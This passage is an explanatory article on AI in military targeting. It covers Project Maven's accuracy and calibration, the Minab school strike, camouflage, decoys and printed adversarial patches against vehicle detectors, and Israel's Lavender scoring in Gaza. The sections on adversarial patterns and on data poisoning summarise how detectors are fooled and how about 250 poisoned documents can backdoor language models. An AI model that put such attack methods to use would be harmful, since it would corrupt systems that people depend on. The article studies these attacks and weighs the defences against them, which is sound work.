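The first algorithms reached analysts in December 2017. They examined each video frame separately and often found an object in one frame but missed it in the next, so the marks on the screen flickered. At 30 frames per second, a detector that finds a vehicle in 80% of frames misses it in six frames every second on average. Special operators in Somalia found the flickering distracting and disconnected the software. A Maven contractor then worked alongside them to adjust it, and during a live raid an algorithm marked someone hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had missed.

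Reports of Maven's early accuracy seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a figure of about 80% for people, vehicles and building types, one week into combat trials. Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Both could be true if the first figure is closer to recall and the second describes precision, since a model can find most real objects while marking many things that are not there. The figures may also come from different places, because Maven sent early algorithms to both the Middle East and Somalia.

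Models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The people had presumably changed much less than the background, so the models appear to have relied on the background, as radar researchers had measured with parked vehicles. But nobody has published a test that deletes the people from Maven's footage, and thick vegetation, which hides people from any observer, could also explain the drop.

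### Snow and tanks in Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find Russian equipment. The models had again not been trained for the conditions, and Manson said in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, that they weren't adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The team gathered more satellite images, pressed its contractors to retrain the algorithms overnight, and used the long Russian column advancing on Kyiv as training material. Tanks whose turrets had been blown off also caused difficulty. In 2021 and 2022 the program reduced more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

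By May 2022 the corps was regularly passing locations to the Ukrainians, calling them "points of interest" rather than "targets." Kraus reports that it passed 70 on some days, with a record of 267.

Maven remained much less accurate than people. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy fell to 30% in snow (York, 2024, *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*). York does not report soldiers' accuracy in snow, so the gap in those conditions is unknown. York also gives no false-alarm rate.

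False alarms were common, at least in satellite and drone searches of large areas. Long after its introduction in Ukraine, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometer, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, a search of a 10-by-10-kilometer area would produce 1,000 incorrect detections, and an analyst would have to check every detection before passing anything on.

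These figures are old, and Maven's developers have since retrained and replaced its models. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the wider system has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no newer accuracy rate to compare with the 60%.

### Right 25% of the time, 90% confident

An Air Force experiment showed that a model's estimate of its own reliability can also fail when its accuracy does. Major General Daniel Simpson described the test in December 2021, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The experimental program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. It then received data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and was right about 25% of the time while reporting about 90% confidence.

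Confidence here is only the probability that the model puts out. A model is well calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 detections marked 90% are correct. Engineers commonly measure the mismatch by sorting outputs into groups with similar confidence and averaging the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |confidenceᵦ − accuracyᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of outputs in a group and *N* is the total number of outputs. If every output in Simpson's example belonged to one group, the error would be |0.90 − 0.25| = 0.65. A user who believed the display would expect 10 errors in 100 detections and get 75.

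This can happen because training pushes the model's outputs toward certainty on images like those in the training set. That certainty may be justified for images taken at an angle, where the model is usually right. But a missile seen from above may lack the features the model learned to associate with missiles, while a truck or shadow happens to have them. The model will then give the truck or shadow a high score. The score doesn't account for how much the new image differs from the training images.

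A common safeguard is to hide detections below some confidence threshold, say 80%. A user who applied that rule to this program's overhead data could still have received mostly wrong detections. Developers can adjust a model's probabilities by comparing them with the correct answers on held-out images, but they would have seen no need to if those images came from the first sensor. They needed labeled overhead images, which the training set lacked. Simpson blamed the choice of training data.

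Simpson gave round figures in a talk, and the number of images behind them is not public. Shaya's radar networks lost accuracy in much the same way when the viewing angle changed, so the 25% figure is plausible.

### From government analysts to a $708 million contract

The best-known of Project Maven's products is Maven Smart System, a map-based program built by the data company Palantir that combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepts and other sources. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 sources to it by 2024. Objects that Maven's vision models detect appear in yellow boxes on the user's screen. The user can select an object, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack in the same program.

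In 2022 the Pentagon divided the work. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, took over the vision models. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the Smart System licenses and managed the system's text functions. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that office to take over the whole Smart System and made the system a permanent budget item.

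The NGA's demand for labels grew with the program. In July 2024 it gave the labeling company Scale AI a temporary contract for Maven (NGA, *Contract Announcements*). Two months later it invited bids for a much larger contract called Sequoia, worth up to $708 million, which NGA (2024) described as its largest data-labeling effort to date. In September 2025 the agency chose Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company that later also sold Ukrainian drone video, for a three-year term with an option for four more years (Washington Technology, *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract*, 2025). Its partners include BAE Systems and the satellite company Vantor, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*.

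The $708 million is a ceiling, and Sequoia also serves other programs and some text models, so the figure doesn't show how much Maven spends on labeling. Even so, it is about ten times the roughly $70 million that all of Maven had cost in 2017, when Cukor thought the government's own staff should prepare the data.

Labeling also requires recordings, which the military did not always keep. When the Maven team wanted to train a model to find submarines, it learned that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. The Navy resisted at first but eventually supplied the data. The program also collected large amounts of new imagery in the Pacific for models that recognize Chinese warships. In tests on small drone boats, the algorithms could recognize Chinese destroyers but sometimes lost track of a ship because of spray on the lens.

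### The case for speed

Supporters argue that Maven lets a few people do work that once took hundreds and that it detects things people miss. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, about 20 people from the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had used more than 2,000 staff, in exercises in 2023 and 2024. The volume of imagery is also a problem outside the military. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

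In the best example of a missed object, American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd who had walked into view 40 seconds earlier. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. This compares a person directly with the software, but it is a single case, and the account omits how many other things the software marked.

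Maven's supporters also cite the 2021 strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul, in which Maven was not used. One team member later wrote that the ten would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone cameras. Running Maven's 2021 models on the recorded video, as the team did with the shepherd, would show whether the software could have detected the people, but not whether the commander would have called off the strike.

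Critics answer that faster targeting leads to more strikes. If a better system cut the share of strikes that hit the wrong target from 2% to 1%, but the number of strikes rose from 1,000 to 5,000, mistaken strikes would rise from 20 to 50. So the effect on civilians depends on how many targets commanders choose to attack as well as on accuracy.

The number of targets has risen. In February 2024 Central Command used Maven to narrow down targets for more than 85 airstrikes in Iraq and Syria, and to locate rocket launchers in Yemen. In 2026, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and more than 12,000 by early April. CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven Smart System. Manson cautions that AI need not be the cause of these totals, although Central Command has said AI tools cut some steps from days or hours to as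 little as seconds. The system used Anthropic's language model Claude as well as vision models. According to Manson, Claude sped up the steps that lead to a decision but did not find targets in images.

People still order the strikes, but one officer described approving the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession as "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media (2026), drawing on Manson's reporting, warns that the pace is eroding the ability to cross-check, which is when automation bias does the most damage.

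### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing at least 165 schoolchildren, teachers and parents, according to Just Security. A preliminary US military inquiry found that the building had once belonged to a neighboring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as a military target. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report citing two people with knowledge of the matter who also said an intelligence error was probable.

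Three sources later told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency," had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts about it, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Few people were left to check because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one, as Air Force Times reported in March, citing Politico.

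In July members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon publish the findings of its investigation into the strike on an Iranian school (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September Bloomberg described a still-unreleased internal review that named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. Erfan (2026) relayed these findings in a partisan newsletter under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which mentions only AI as a cause.

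The known error was an outdated label in a record, which nobody changed after the building became a school. None of these accounts describes a vision model mistaking the school for a naval building. Software that ranks targets from such records can work as designed and still recommend the school. If officials relied on it instead of a fresh check, as the reported review suggests, AI contributed to the deaths without making a recognition error.

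A model that mistakes rocks for buildings needs better training images, but an outdated record requires a recent photograph, a person to examine it, and a rule that blocks a strike until that person has done so. At an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets in a day would take 125 people working eight-hour shifts.

An error in a target list can also become an error in a model. If developers use an old list to label satellite images, a school still listed as part of a naval base becomes a training example of a naval base. The model may then mistake other schools for naval bases, including ones that were never on any list.

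## Decoys, camouflage and poisoned data since 2018

Adversarial deception is an enemy's deliberate change to appearance, signals or data that makes a model err. Soldiers who notice that drones keep finding their trucks will paint the trucks, cover them or park dummies beside them, and the next day's footage will show trucks that look different. Project Maven's models also lost accuracy in snow and jungle, but those conditions did not change in response to the models, as an enemy does.

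Suppose a detector finds 95% of trucks in plain green paint but only 40% of trucks with a striped pattern. If 2% of trucks have stripes, the detector still finds about 94% of all trucks, and its developers may never notice the weakness. An enemy who notices it can paint stripes on every truck, and the detector will then find only 40% of them.

### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training minimizes a model's average error over the training images. Robust training minimizes the average error after an imaginary enemy has made the worst permitted change to each image:

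minimize over *θ*: average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *δ* in *S* of error(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is an image, *y* its label, *θ* the model's internal numbers and *f* the model's output. The change to the image is *δ*, and *S* is the set of changes the developer allows. For each training image, the program searches *S* for the change that causes the largest error. It then adjusts the model to reduce the error on the changed image.

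The model learns to withstand only the changes in the set *S*. If *S* allows each pixel's brightness to change by at most 3%, training prepares the model for faint noise. A net over a turret changes thousands of pixels by much more than that, so the training offers no protection against it. Developers can enlarge *S*, but they have to describe the new changes in a form a program can search, and nobody can list every cover soldiers might improvise.

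Enlarging *S* also has a logical limit. If *S* is large enough to turn a picture of a tank under branches into a picture of branches alone, the formula requires the model to label the same picture both "tank" and "no tank."

### From altered pixels to a cardboard box

Research on these attacks began with digital images. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to notice could make image classifiers fail. Later teams printed altered images and found that some still fooled a model when viewed through a camera, as Woo and Lee (2026) recount in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. According to DARPA (2019), a model for self-driving cars read an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit, although any human driver would have understood the sign.

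US Marines fooled a person detector, as former Pentagon policy analyst Paul Scharre recounts in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. The detector belonged to Squad X, a DARPA program meant to make small units more aware of their surroundings, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. DARPA's team spent six days training the system with a group of Marines, Business Insider reports. Eight of the Marines then put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to get close enough to touch it undetected.

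HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* quotes a book passage about how the Marines avoided detection. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, and two more hid under a cardboard box, giggling the whole way. Another stripped the branches from a fir tree and "walked like a fir tree." The system had learned to detect people walking, and its training data presumably contained no somersaults or moving boxes. A human sentry would have investigated a moving box even without having seen one before.

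The story is a single secondhand anecdote, with no count of how often the robot detected Marines who walked normally. But after six days with the system, the Marines had a good idea of what it had been trained on, and a real enemy can gain the same advantage.

In early 2019 DARPA described its program Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). Existing defenses protected against specific attacks defined in advance, and GARD was to develop broader ones. By late 2021 the program had a testbed called Armory, where researchers could test their defenses against known attacks in different scenarios, according to DARPA (2021). Armory used a software library that covered evasion (changing what a model sees), data poisoning, and attempts to copy a model or extract information about its training data.

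GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024. According to DefenseScoop (2024), DARPA official Matt Turek said it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and given some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. "State-of-the-art" compares GARD's defenses with others but doesn't show how many attacks they would stop in the field. A testbed of known attacks can't show that either, because an enemy may try something new.

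### Printed patterns, indoors and outdoors

Researchers usually test an attack on a vehicle detector by pasting a pattern onto a digital photograph. The attack is harder outdoors. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) point out in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* that a printer can't reproduce every color, a pattern has to fit on a flat part of the vehicle, and a camera high above loses the fine detail.

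A "real-world" test of camouflage may not involve a real vehicle. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used model cars at 1:24 scale. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) used a projector and a phone camera placed close to the projector's line of sight, which kept distortion low. Its camouflage fooled the detector in every test, but the researchers did not report the usual accuracy measure because there were so few test images that a single prediction could have shifted it.

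Woo and Lee tested printed patterns on three real cars. They filmed the cars from about 40 meters up and from a drone at about 60 meters, collecting 7,351 frames. They targeted YOLOv3, a widely used detector from 2018 that they had adapted to overhead views, and measured how far each pattern lowered its confidence that an object was present.

| Position of the pattern | Reduction in confidence on digital images | Reduction from a random pattern on digital images | Reduction outdoors |
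|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 73% | 29% | 25% to 80% |
| Around the car | 86% | 21% | 25% to 57% |

The pattern around the car worked best on digital images but was generally weaker than the roof pattern outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint made it less effective, whereas a pattern on the roof moves with the car.

The outdoor range is wide enough to affect whether a car triggers an alert. Suppose a detector gives a bare car a score of 0.9 and raises an alert above 0.5. A 25% reduction would leave a score of about 0.68, which still triggers an alert, but an 80% reduction would leave 0.18, which does not.

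Some of the effect comes from covering part of the car. Woo and Lee also measured mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 for how well a model finds objects, places boxes around them and names them. On digital images, their designed roof pattern reduced mAP from 56 to 6, and a random pattern reduced it to 20. The random pattern therefore produced 36 points of the 50-point drop, although Woo and Lee credit the drop mainly to their design. The outdoor figures compare patterned cars with bare ones, so they do not separate the effect of the design from the effect of covering the car.

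Shrestha and colleagues found the same problem in simulation. Their designed patterns made four detectors miss 3% to 7% of vehicles, but placing any object of the same size on the vehicle produced 50% to 90% of that effect.

They also printed a pattern, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without it. The pattern never hid the vehicle in the 21 pairs of photographs whose effective altitude fell within the simulated range. The probability of 21 failures in a row, (1 − *p*)²¹, falls to 5% when the true success rate *p* is 13.3%, which the team gives as its upper limit. The test therefore does not contradict the simulations, which had predicted 12.1%. The limit may be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera poses. If photographs from the same pose tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to seven attempts, for which the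 same calculation gives a limit of about 35%.

In simulation, success also depended on the camera's height and angle. Against a model that labels every pixel, the printable pattern worked on 69% of vehicles from 19 to 30 meters up but on only 4% from 50 to 63 meters. It worked on 29% of vehicles when the camera looked almost straight down and on none when the view was more than 60° from vertical. The camera on a low drone attacking from the side would view a roof pattern at the steep slant where the pattern was least effective.

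Images of successful attacks can also mislead because the pattern may have been designed for that one image. When Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate pattern for each of 24 simulated images, all 24 worked and hid much of the vehicle beyond the patterns' own edges. A single printable pattern meant for every image worked on 10 of the 24. The lower figure is more realistic because a truck can't change its paint for each video frame.

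Shrestha and colleagues read Woo and Lee's study as evidence of a large gap between digital and physical attacks, while Woo and Lee conclude that the patterns stay effective outdoors. Both readings fit the results, because the patterns lowered the detector's confidence outdoors, but by widely varying amounts. Woo and Lee designed their patterns with full knowledge of the detector. An enemy would usually have to capture that knowledge, and CSIS reports that Ukrainian drone makers encrypt their software partly to prevent this.

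Woo and Lee propose but did not test several defenses, including software that looks for abnormal patterns on vehicles, checks that detections stay consistent from frame to frame, or combines several detectors. They also cite a 2025 comparison of defenses, which found that success at locating a pattern in the image does not reliably predict whether the detector will then find the vehicle.

### Nets, tires and zebra stripes in Ukraine

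Most deception in Ukraine is cruder than these printed patterns. Both armies use inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and camouflage. Russian crews have fitted trucks with logs and tanks with metal cages, and have built "turtle tanks" covered by a shell of improvised armor. Crews add cages and armor mainly to stop explosives, but the additions also change the outline that a model has learned to recognize.

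Camouflage lowers a detector's recall by hiding real targets, while decoys lower its precision by causing false alerts. Suppose a detector finds 80% of real tanks and mistakes 80% of inflatable tanks for real ones. If an enemy puts 50 inflatable tanks among 50 real ones, the detector produces 40 correct alerts and 40 false ones, and adding more decoys lowers its precision further.

Around August 2023, Russia began covering parked bombers with old tires. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in September 2024 that tires on the wings make it hard for many vision models to recognize a plane (Newdick, 2026, *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*). Moore offered this as an example of a general weakness and gave no figures for any particular model.

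In spring 2026, as Ukraine was expanding its drone strikes on supply routes far behind the front, photographs of Russian supply trucks painted with black-and-white stripes or swirls began to appear on social media. The paint resembles the "dazzle" patterns of First World War ships, which made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and range. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, said the paint makes the trucks look unlike the images used to train the drones' classifier. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), he added that any particular pattern would have a "brief shelf life", since developers could retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted trucks. Russia could then change the pattern, and developers would have to retrain the classifier again.

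A spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defense technology platform, said that Russia is "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukrainian developers adapt their systems in response (Euromaidan Press, *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*). People still do much of this work. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reported that machine-learning drones needed operators to modify and retrain their models for new or complex environments.

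How quickly a model learns to detect a new camouflage pattern depends partly on how quickly developers can collect images of it. Images of the most effective patterns may be the slowest to collect, because analysts who mostly watch video flagged by software will rarely see a truck that the software missed.

As of June 2026, nobody had published figures on whether the stripes worked. Newdick gives several reasons for doubt. The paint makes a truck more conspicuous to human eyes, and developers could train a model to look for the stripes, since nothing else at the front has them. Infrared cameras may be unaffected. Brave1 says that a human always authorizes a strike, and an operator who sees a striped truck will probably recognize it. The stripes are more likely to help earlier, while the software is searching for targets to show the operator.

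### The claim that AI sees through camouflage

CSIS states in the summary of its study that AI software "counters decoys and camouflage, which can deceive the human eye," but it also calls them one of the most pressing challenges for target recognition and says they confound both algorithms and people. Both statements could be true of different models or different kinds of camouflage, but the study gives no detection rates that would show which kinds the software handles well. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in a press release, *Kateryna Chernohorenko*, that training on new data has improved detection even of tanks camouflaged in forests, but it gives no accuracy figure either.

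In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues at the Dutch research organization TNO trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. It scored 86.6 mAP on similar photographs but 56.8 on 303 photographs of vehicles under branches, nets or multispectral camouflage, which is meant to work against several kinds of sensor.

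The team then used the image-editing model Qwen to add artificial camouflage to the training photographs. After training on a mix of original and edited images, the detector reached 69.9 mAP on the real camouflaged vehicles. Its score on vehicles without camouflage did not fall, and was still about 18 points higher than its score on camouflaged ones.

Even drawing black bars across the training photographs raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 62.6. Nearly half of the improvement could therefore come from training on partly hidden vehicles, without realistic branches or nets.

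Image editing could let developers retrain for new camouflage sooner, because they would not have to wait for thousands of real examples. But the editing model has to be able to depict the camouflage accurately. Qwen produced convincing branches and nets, and the score for vehicles under branches rose from 54 to 74. It did not reproduce multispectral camouflage well from a written description, and training on those images lowered the score for that type from 75 to 71. After the team adapted Qwen with only 14 image pairs, each based on a photograph of real multispectral camouflage, the score reached 80.

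Most of the photographs were ground-level close-ups in which a person could easily see the vehicle, so the test mainly measured whether the detector could tell one type of vehicle from another. The results give no detection rate for finding a camouflaged tank in a forest from a drone. They do support a narrower version of the claim, that a model can learn to recognize vehicles under a kind of camouflage its developers already know.

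Other sensors may help more than further training on photographs. CSIS describes a Skydio drone with a thermal camera that lets operators judge whether a vehicle has run recently. An unheated inflatable tank would look wrong in a thermal image, even if it was convincing in daylight. The enemy can respond, for example by heating the decoy.

### Poisoned training data

Camouflage changes the input to a trained model, while data poisoning corrupts the data used to train it. Poisoning can lower the model's accuracy in general or create a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally until its input contains a particular phrase or visual mark.

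Battlefield data is exposed to poisoning because much of it comes from people whom the developers don't control. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies train some models on open-source data from social media, where the enemy can also post. A volunteer who labels images may be careless or hostile. A captured phone or drone may hold files that the enemy altered or planted. Ukraine's ePPO app, which civilians use to report missiles and drones, reduces the related risk of anonymous false reports by making users prove their identity through a government app, though they can still make honest mistakes.

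In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Davies and Gal (2025) reported joint work with Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute on language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. As few as 250 malicious documents could create a backdoor in any of the models, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. This contradicts researchers' long-held assumption that an attacker would need to control some percentage of a model's training data. The poisoned documents made up as little as 0.00016% of the training data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*.

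For a large military archive, it matters a great deal whether poisoning requires a percentage of the data or a fixed number of samples. If it required 1%, an attacker would have to insert 50,000 frames into Ukraine's 5 million annotated frames, but if 250 were enough, they would make up only 0.005% of the collection. The experiment used text, though, and the number may be quite different for image detectors. Its results apply more directly to language models for military staff, especially those built on a model trained on public internet text.

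No public account describes one side in a war poisoning the other's model, but this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. An army that discovered poisoned data would have good reason to keep quiet, and one that missed it might blame the resulting errors on poor labeling.

Decoys can also corrupt training data without access to the enemy's computers. If an annotator labels an inflatable tank "tank," the next model trained on that data learns to classify inflatable tanks as real ones. If a drone then hits the decoy and the unit records a destroyed tank, the record seems to confirm the label.

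Developers can reduce the risk by recording where each file came from, having a second person check labels, and comparing models trained with and without a doubtful source. They can also keep a test set that only trusted staff have handled. It can reveal a general loss of accuracy, but a backdoored model can still score normally if no test image contains the mark that activates the backdoor.

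## Gaza, 2021 to 2025: scoring people as suspected militants

Anyone can correct the label on an inflatable tank by looking at it up close, but membership of an armed group is much harder to check. A fighter in civilian clothes looks like anyone else, so an army has to infer membership from things it can record, such as phone calls and changes of address. A model trained on those inferences learns from a proxy for membership rather than from direct observation of it.

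*'Lavender'* (Abraham 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, is the most detailed public account of such a model. It is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who described a program called Lavender that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The Israeli military denies that it uses AI to identify militants.

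### Learning from known members

An ordinary classifier trains on examples of both classes, such as tanks and empty fields. An intelligence service has files on people it believes to be militants, but it rarely has a list of people it has confirmed are not. Positive-unlabeled learning works without such a list. Developers train the model on the people in these files and a large unlabeled population, mostly civilians but with some undiscovered militants. The model learns what distinguishes the people in the files, then ranks everyone else by resemblance to them.

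Write *y* = 1 for a member, *s* = 1 for a person on the service's list, and *x* for a person's recorded data. The model can learn only the probability that someone is on the list. If every member had the same chance *c* of being listed, that probability would be proportional to the one the service wants:

P(*s* = 1 | *x*) = *c* × P(*y* = 1 | *x*)

If the list were a random fifth of all members, an output of 0.1 would mean a 50% probability of membership. But an intelligence service lists the people it has watched. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, and those were the people it now wanted Lavender to find. If the list consisted mainly of commanders, the model would have learned their habits. It could then miss a foot soldier who seldom phones anyone and give a high score to a civilian who organizes things by phone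 all day. This is an inference, since the list is not public.

In February 2023, before the war, the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a talk about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the military had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch (2024) identified the method as positive-unlabeled learning and believes the tool was either Lavender or another program based on the same technology. According to Abraham, the speaker said that the unit ranks the results and sets a threshold, and that people make the final decision.

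A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the head of Unit 8200, describes a "target machine" much like Lavender that scores people. Its examples of features that could raise a person's score include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. Sariel writes that people choose the first features and the machine later finds others on its own. The book does not name Lavender, so nobody outside the military can say which features Lavender used.

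War can change how strongly these features indicate membership. On October 13, 2023, Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, and after that a new address did little to distinguish militants from other people. Suppose that 30% of militants and 3% of other people had moved recently before the war. A recent move would multiply the odds of membership by ten. If 80% of both groups have moved since, a move should not change the odds, but a model trained on the old data will still multiply them by ten for that 80%. The order of the ranking might barely change, yet far more people would cross a fixed threshold. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) reports that Unit 8200 adjusted the algorithm during the first weeks of the war, which may have corrected for this.

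### A loose definition of "member"

One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defense workers, in the training data. The source worried less about those workers than about everyone whose communications resembled theirs.

A hypothetical example shows how including civil defense workers in the training list can affect other people's scores. Suppose that 5% of fighters, 80% of civil defense workers and 1% of the general population call an emergency dispatch number several times a week. If the list contains only fighters, the habit is five times as common on the list as in the population. If one in ten people on the list is a civil defense worker, 12.5% of the list has the habit, and the model treats it as more than twice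 as incriminating as before. This affects anyone with the habit, including an ambulance driver who was never on the list.

The officers said that Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defense workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using a phone that an operative had once owned. In the last two cases, the score may have been right about the operative, but the military attached it to the wrong person, an error that a cleaner training list would not prevent.

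Some cases have no obvious right label. One source asked whether a person who had left Hamas, or who helped it without drawing a salary, counted as an operative. Human Rights Watch says the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organizations in the West Bank as terrorist groups. If developers used similarly broad definitions for a targeting model, those definitions would cause errors even if the model learned them perfectly.

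### How officers say they used the scores

Abraham's sources said Lavender analyzed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated nearly all of them from 1 to 100. Before the war, officers had to gather evidence on each person they proposed to kill, a process the military reserved for senior commanders. After the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023, the military decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, regardless of rank. There were tens of thousands of them, too many for officers to assess under the old procedure.

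About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found the system 90% accurate. The military then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence, according to the sources. B. described spending about 20 seconds on each person, checking only that the target was a man. The reasoning was that the military wings had no women, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake.

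At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 37,000 people in about 26 eight-hour days. At an hour each, it would take 4,625 days. The short check could catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his son or brother. B. said that phones passed to other men caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered their family home, where the air force often bombed them. Two sources said that in the first weeks the military allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

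Software also used a proxy to estimate how many civilians were in a house. It took the number of people who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighborhood's residents who seemed to have left. If half had left, a house with ten registered residents counted as five people. This method can be accurate for a neighborhood as a whole but wrong for nearly every house in it, because some houses stand empty while displaced families crowd into others. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

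The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. One said that the military bombed junior militants en masse only in the first week or two, and stopped mainly to save bombs, but the sweeping approval of Lavender's lists reportedly came only after about two weeks. Another said that, a few weeks later, the tracking software came to include everyone Lavender had marked. It is therefore unknown how many of the marked people the air force attacked. The Guardian's report does not settle this, because it draws on the same six officers' accounts, which Abraham shared with the newspaper before publication.

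### What a 10% error rate means

If 10% of the 37,000 marked people were wrongly marked, there were 3,700 errors. The sources' "accuracy" figure is actually precision, since staff checked only people Lavender had selected. If Lavender rated nearly all 2.3 million residents, it wrongly marked about one in 600 of the people who were not militants. Because militants were such a small share of the population, even this low rate produced thousands of errors.

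If the sample contained 300 people, the true error rate could plausibly lie between 6.6% and 13.4% because of sampling error. That would be roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people out of 37,000.

A larger uncertainty is what the checkers counted as correct. Abraham writes in one place that the sample measured "affiliation with Hamas" and in another that the 10% were not members of its military wing. A clerk in a Hamas-run ministry would count as affiliated with Hamas but not as a member of its military wing. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the people who built the training list, they would have missed the errors caused by that definition.

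The threshold also moved. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores, and that superiors shouted at them to produce more. Lowering the threshold usually adds people about whom the evidence is weaker. Suppose it adds 10,000, half of them wrongly marked:

| | Marked | Correct | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 37,000 | 33,300 | 3,700 | 90% |
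| Added by the lower threshold | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Total | 47,000 | 38,300 | 8,700 | about 81% |

Lowering the threshold makes the list 27% longer and more than doubles the number of people wrongly marked. An officer deciding whether to lower it should consider that only 50% of the people about to be added are correctly marked, since a check of the whole list would show 81%.

The 10,000 figure is invented, but the real figures have the same problem. According to B., 37,000 was a peak, and the total changed with how broadly the military defined a Hamas operative. If staff drew their sample when the threshold was stricter, more than 10% of the 37,000 were probably misidentified.

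The size of Lavender's list does not prove that it marked too many people. Its 37,000 names exceed prewar American and Israeli estimates of the membership of Hamas's military wing, which The Guardian puts at 25,000 to 30,000, but Lavender was also used to identify members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. By 2025 an Israeli intelligence database listed 47,653 people as active in the two groups' military wings, according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*. If that database was right and 33,300 of Lavender's marks were correct, its list included about 70% of the members. This comparison is rough because the database may include people who joined during the war.

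### The military's account

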